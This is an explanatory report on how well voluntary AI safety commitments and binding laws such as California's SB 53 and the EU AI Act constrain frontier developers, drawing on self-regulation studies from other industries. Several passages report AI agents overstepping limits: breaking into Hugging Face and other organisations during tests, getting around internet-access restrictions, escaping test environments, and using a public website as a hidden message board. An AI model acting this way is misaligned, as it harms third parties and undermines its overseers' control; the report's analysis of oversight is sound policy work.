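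The study also can't show what the promises changed, because it doesn't compare the signatories with companies that didn't sign or with their own earlier conduct. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies have to do that anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average and the next eight 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

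Good documents don't guarantee safe conduct, either. OpenAI scored highest in the study, but its agents broke into Hugging Face about a year and a half after the period the study covered.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it how much risk was too much. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations signed later.

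By GovAI's count, 12 companies, including Anthropic, had a framework a year after the deadline. Even if all 12 signed at Seoul, at least a quarter of the signatories had not published anything comparable. Most of the leading American developers, whose models matter most, had published frameworks.

At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly.

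### The letter to Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. When Fortune (2025) asked about this in April, Google DeepMind said the model had been tested before release. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the company published a model card on 16 April that mentioned no outside testers. Twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

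PauseAI organised an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asking it to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. PauseAI's British volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The letter came out on 29 August with the signatures of 60 UK parliamentarians (Fortune, 2025), including Lord Browne, who also supports ControlAI.

PauseAI says Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks by publishing the report weeks after the public could use the model. It also says Google plainly broke a second promise by not explaining, even after reporters asked, whether outsiders such as governments had taken part in the assessment.

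Google DeepMind denied breaking any promise. A spokesperson told TIME, "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and said that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

The accusation about outside testers is better supported. Google reportedly gave AISI no access before the release and named the institute only in this reply, five months later. The complaint about the late report is harder to prove because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing one. Under a statute with the same duties, a regulator could have demanded the report and a court could have interpreted the wording, but PauseAI could only embarrass the company. Still, the promise gave campaigners a standard to hold Google to, and about as many parliamentarians signed this letter as had signed ControlAI's statement by the summer of 2025.

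### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original framework set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. No other promise by a leading developer came as close to what campaigners for a ban want.

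Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group.

- Tests often can't tell whether a model has passed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer rules out a serious risk but doesn't establish one. Longer laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful models exist before they finish.
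- Governments have acted slowly and now care more about competition and economic growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that says nobody can currently protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

All of these reflect a worry that pausing alone could do harm. If Anthropic stopped and less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

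Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

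Suppose instead that Anthropic and a careless rival are both a month away from a highly capable model. Anthropic has no commitment to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and its rival isn't safe. This is the race campaigners fear most. This gap in Anthropic's policy also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for competitors' behavior.

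Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in April, added that the company may pause in other cases too. In the July version, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision with the company. The July changes also reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see unredacted versions of its regular risk reports, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. The company says some information in the reports is too sensitive to share so widely.

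Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it seemed to bind the company even when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic says no developer has yet paused while others raced ahead, so it gave up the pledge before facing that disadvantage.

The new policy improves on the old one in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review it. These duties are easier to check than a promise to pause in circumstances nobody could define. But Anthropic can change them too, with its board's approval.

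### The pauses of 2026

Within months, companies paused some of their work, mostly because their agents had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and an Axios report from August say that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on work aimed at deploying its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

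OpenAI paused again in September. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would suspend all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Meta said it had also delayed a model over safety concerns.

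These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI gave up a release while several rivals were close behind it, though no law on frontier AI required it to. But Anthropic had originally pledged to stop before a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, whereas most of these pauses followed an incident. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its first pause.

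The pauses also took place under some legal pressure. By September, officials in several states were demanding answers from OpenAI, and bills in Congress could have shut down its work. OpenAI might have paused anyway, since it had an interest in preventing its agents from attacking anyone else.

### The White House Accord

President Trump's administration has tried two voluntary schemes. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models before release because he feared it would slow American companies down. He signed a revised version in June without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). Companies could choose whether to take part.

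On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the Accord isn't limited to superintelligence in the campaigners' sense. Trump had ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page asking each company for four layers of control:

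1. Monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems unintentionally.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and fixing any problems.
3. Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive the results.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later put into law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments, so the new promises cover fewer of the large developers.

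According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. If they keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a full year before the Illinois law requires them. This is good evidence that voluntary standards are faster.

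Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the company making them, and open to public checking. The Accord now has dates, which the White House commitments of 2023 mostly lacked, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor. It is much weaker on what the auditor has to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a method of testing, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of tests and still claim to have met its commitment. By contrast, the Illinois auditor will have a statute to check the company against.

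### When companies ask for rules

The companies that made these commitments have also said that voluntary commitments aren't enough. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules.

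In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, which it can do whatever its rivals decide. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for developers to coordinate how fast they advance and for governments to cooperate worldwide, neither of which Anthropic can bring about by itself. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law unless a government allowed it.

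An evaluator inside the company could see problems that never appear in a model card. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it. The promise also gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous project. The appeal addresses the real difficulty, which is that each developer fears being overtaken, but so far it has produced only statements of support.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, executives who had asked for regulation signed an agreement that Trump described as self-policing. Their requests may have been insincere, since a company risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes. They may also have been sincere, because a company can want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, just as a country might want a treaty but not disarm first. Support for a particular bill with duties and penalties is better evidence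 of what a company wants. Anthropic supported such a bill in Illinois. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it opposed SB 53 and later asked California to strengthen it.

### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association then set up Responsible Care, a programme its members had to join, with codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. For years, members who fell short faced no explicit penalty.

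In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and may have reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name without doing the work. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for the kind of company that joined and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent.

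In a separate study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care greatly reduced accidents. The two findings may be compatible, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may injure its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary rules should work better against failures that embarrass the developer, such as a stolen model or a rogue agent, than against a risk that the whole world shares.

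American nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute improved safety because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Executives whose plants did badly had to face their peers, and a federal regulator that could close plants backed up the institute. AI companies share some of that interest in one another's safety, since the Hugging Face breach brought scrutiny to every leading laboratory, but no federal regulator has comparable powers over them.

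The possibility of regulation can change what companies do. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members. The researchers took higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely. In their theory, companies improve just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the effort. A company that sees a 30 per cent chance of a law costing it $100m should be willing to spend up to $30m on voluntary measures that would certainly prevent the law. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the limit falls to $5m.

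But threatening a particular company may not be the best way to make it keep its promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites that were subject to clean air law and had promised to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

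These studies give campaigners a reason to keep pressing for bills that may not pass. By late September 2026, with several frontier AI bills in Congress and an election weeks away, six companies had agreed to audits that the industry had got removed from SB 53 a year earlier. Fear of legislation may have contributed to their decision, as may alarm at what their own agents had done. If fear of legislation did contribute, their effort is likely to fade once they think Congress has lost interest, unless an inspector is still checking.

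## The EU AI Act and whether companies comply more under binding rules

The European Union's AI Act already puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break them. Many of these developers also made voluntary commitments and fall under California's SB 53, so comparing their conduct under each gives some idea of whether binding rules change behaviour.

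### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It regulated AI according to how it was used. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had strict duties, but the developer of the underlying model would have had none. The Future of Life Institute objected that summer that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to every product built on it, and that the small businesses making those products couldn't fix it.

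In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the national governments' talks, proposed that a general-purpose system shouldn't fall under the law merely because a company had put it on the market. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 to put duties on general-purpose systems that customers could put to high-risk uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, so it wasn't the reason the subject entered the text. Its release is probably why the European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted by 499 to 28 for a position that put specific duties on the developers of large models.

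Companies lobbied to keep the Act's duties on their customers. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME later obtained, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

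In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came close to replacing the new duties with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have carried no penalties at first. Two young AI developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, wanted lighter rules, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue, and the Future of Life Institute campaigned to keep the duties binding.

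The two sides settled in December after three days of talks. Parliament kept legal duties backed by fines. The three governments got light rules for most models and a code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying.

The Future of Life Institute deserves some credit for raising the subject of general-purpose models more than a year before ChatGPT made it popular. Parliament had more influence on the final compromise, because it had a veto and had already voted for its position. Without the institute's campaign, legislators would probably still have had to add rules on these models after ChatGPT's release, but they would have had less time to work out what the rules should be.

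### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" have four further duties:

- Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
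- Assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay".
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders–Casar pause uses the same threshold. A provider can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt. The Commission can also classify a dangerous model below the threshold as having systemic risk. That power partly answers Gavin Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

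The maximum fine is €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500m. The Act doesn't forbid building superintelligence or require developers to get permission to train a model. It is much closer to what Encode and ARI want than to what ControlAI wants.

### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits a developer to writing a safety framework and giving it to the AI Office. It also sets deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

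Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Unlike a company that stayed out of the White House commitments, Meta must still meet every duty in the Act and find another way to show that it complies.

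### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about the security of their models, outside testing and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

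That second set is good evidence that a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance when nobody can punish a breach. Some of the companies may have had an excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, companies that had ignored the informal approach took notice only after a formal request.

The Commission also began asking about the summer's breaches. At a press briefing on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*, citing Euronews).

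The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. By early December, the Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone under these rules, but California's attorney general had already sued OpenAI.

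Enforcement could stay slow. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. The office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may help it more than extra inspectors would, because employees are the most likely to know that a company skipped a test. The Commission also has to consider Donald Trump's reaction. When it announced an €890m fine for Google under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

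A legal right to test a model may not be enough to get access to it. By May, before its powers began, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission eventually tested Mythos, after months of delay that followed American export control orders. It can now fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it can't overrule the US government.

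### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack mainly on a model it had not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected while a model is in development.

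Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The Act's wording gives each side some support. The exemption is broad, but the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks that arise from developing a model. An agent that breaks into a real company's servers is also operating in real-world conditions, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

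A court may have to decide whether the Commission has power over models that companies use only internally. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU has the same gap as Britain's approach of regulating AI at the point of use. A company could avoid the rules by keeping its most dangerous model for internal work.

### The Omnibus delay and the cost of the rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Omnibus. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place. From 2 December, it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

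In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a broader two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would leave Europe further behind the United States and China.

Much of the evidence on cost concerns the parts of the law that the Omnibus delayed. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the think tank had misused their figures. The CEPS estimate of a 17 per cent overhead applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

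Critics have better evidence from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps presumably made money by misusing people's data, but others would have been useful. Their loss is a good reason to worry about any rule that applies to thousands of small firms.

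Compliance costs are a much weaker argument against duties on the largest developers, as with the American state laws. Even 100 extra staff costing $400,000 each would take only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year. The greater risk is that developers release models late in Europe or not at all. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its dispute was mainly about data protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling their models in Europe since the duties began. Economists will need several more years of data to tell whether the rules have reduced investment.

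### Publishing a safety framework

Most leading American developers published their safety frameworks voluntarily, so binding rules don't explain the first ones. The law may have made more difference to xAI, which was slower to act. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said it would finish it within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025, about three weeks after signing the safety chapter of the EU's code and in the same month that the AI Act's duties took effect. xAI may have been about to finish the framework anyway.

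California's SB 53 added a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nobody outside the company can settle whether it did, and the state has announced no penalty. The attorney general can still take OpenAI to court, an option PauseAI didn't have against Google over the Seoul commitments.

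California's SB 53 and the EU duties both applied in February 2026, but neither stopped Anthropic from weakening its voluntary policy by dropping its pledge to pause. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any important change to its framework, but lets the company decide what the framework contains. Anthropic had also written a separate framework for California, so the pledge was not in the document that a court could enforce.

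The European version is harder for outsiders to check. Under the code, a developer gives its full framework to the AI Office but needs to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full text lets the AI Office ask better questions than campaigners can with a summary, but if the office overlooks a weak framework, nobody else may notice.

### Reporting a serious incident

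The incidents of 2026 allow a closer comparison, because the same events came under all three regimes.

| Incident | Public disclosure | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | By OpenAI on 21 July | Below the threshold for a report | OpenAI reported it |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, a software registry, May | By outside researchers on 11 September | Unknown | No formal report by 18 September |
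| OpenAI's agents use a German-language website as a message board | Known by September | Unknown | No formal report by 18 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By Anthropic on 30 July | Unknown | Anthropic told the Commission before the public |

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and went public two days later. Officials confirm in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI had told the Commission by then, well within the code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU's broader duty therefore gave a regulator information about the attack that California's law did not entitle the state to receive.

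The Commission couldn't impose fines until August, so the threat of a fine doesn't explain why OpenAI reported the attack. OpenAI may have wanted to comply with a legal duty that would soon be enforceable. It was also about to make the attack public, and may have preferred that officials not learn of it from the news.

The RubyGems episode is a better test because OpenAI had not disclosed it publicly. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had sent no formal report, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading its reporting duty narrowly.

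The Act's definition of a serious incident can be read narrowly. It covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised these terms as vague. A break-in that causes alarm but little damage could fall outside the definition. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

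The definition also excludes warning signs that appear before anyone is harmed. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Nobody had been harmed yet, so probably neither law required a report, even though a report would have been most useful then. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

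Voluntary disclosure also produced a lot of information. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes this review as probably a response to OpenAI's case. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. No regulator had ordered either company to publish. But each company chose when to disclose, and some of Anthropic's breaches dated back to April.

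On this evidence, companies inform officials more reliably under binding rules than under promises, as long as the legal definition of an incident clearly covers the event. Where the definition is vague, companies seem to decide for themselves whether to report, much as they would without a law. The sample is a handful of incidents at two companies, and California has yet to publish a summary of the reports it receives. Nobody knows how many incidents the companies have left unreported under either law.

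### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cared only about money would compare what it gains by breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion. By skipping a required test it could release a model a month early and earn an extra $50m. If the chance that a regulator catches and fines it is 10 per cent, the expected penalty at the EU maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is

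0.10 × $600m = $60m,

so skipping the test would lose it $10m on average. The table compares this with the largest penalties for a single violation in California and New York.

| Penalty | Fine | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, maximum | $1m | $0.1m | Even certainty isn't enough |
| New York, later violation | $3m | $0.3m | Even certainty isn't enough |
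| EU, maximum | $600m | $60m | About 8.3% |
| EU, one-fortieth of the maximum | $15m | $1.5m | Even certainty isn't enough |

The table includes the last row because the Commission seldom imposes the maximum fine. It fined Google €890m under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. Google's parent company had sales of about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly 0.25 per cent of turnover, or one-fortieth of the maximum. If the Commission treated AI developers the same way, the company in the example would save money by skipping the test and paying the fine.

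A court would have to count more than 50 violations at $1m each to cancel out the gain, so SB 53 probably relies more on companies' fear of bad publicity than on its fines.

The European Commission's power to take a model off the market may deter companies more than any fine. If the developer in the example made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a three-month suspension would cost it $1 billion in revenue. But European customers would also lose the model, and Trump would probably retaliate, so the Commission has strong reasons to hesitate. It has not yet used the power against any general-purpose model, so companies have to guess how likely it is to do so.
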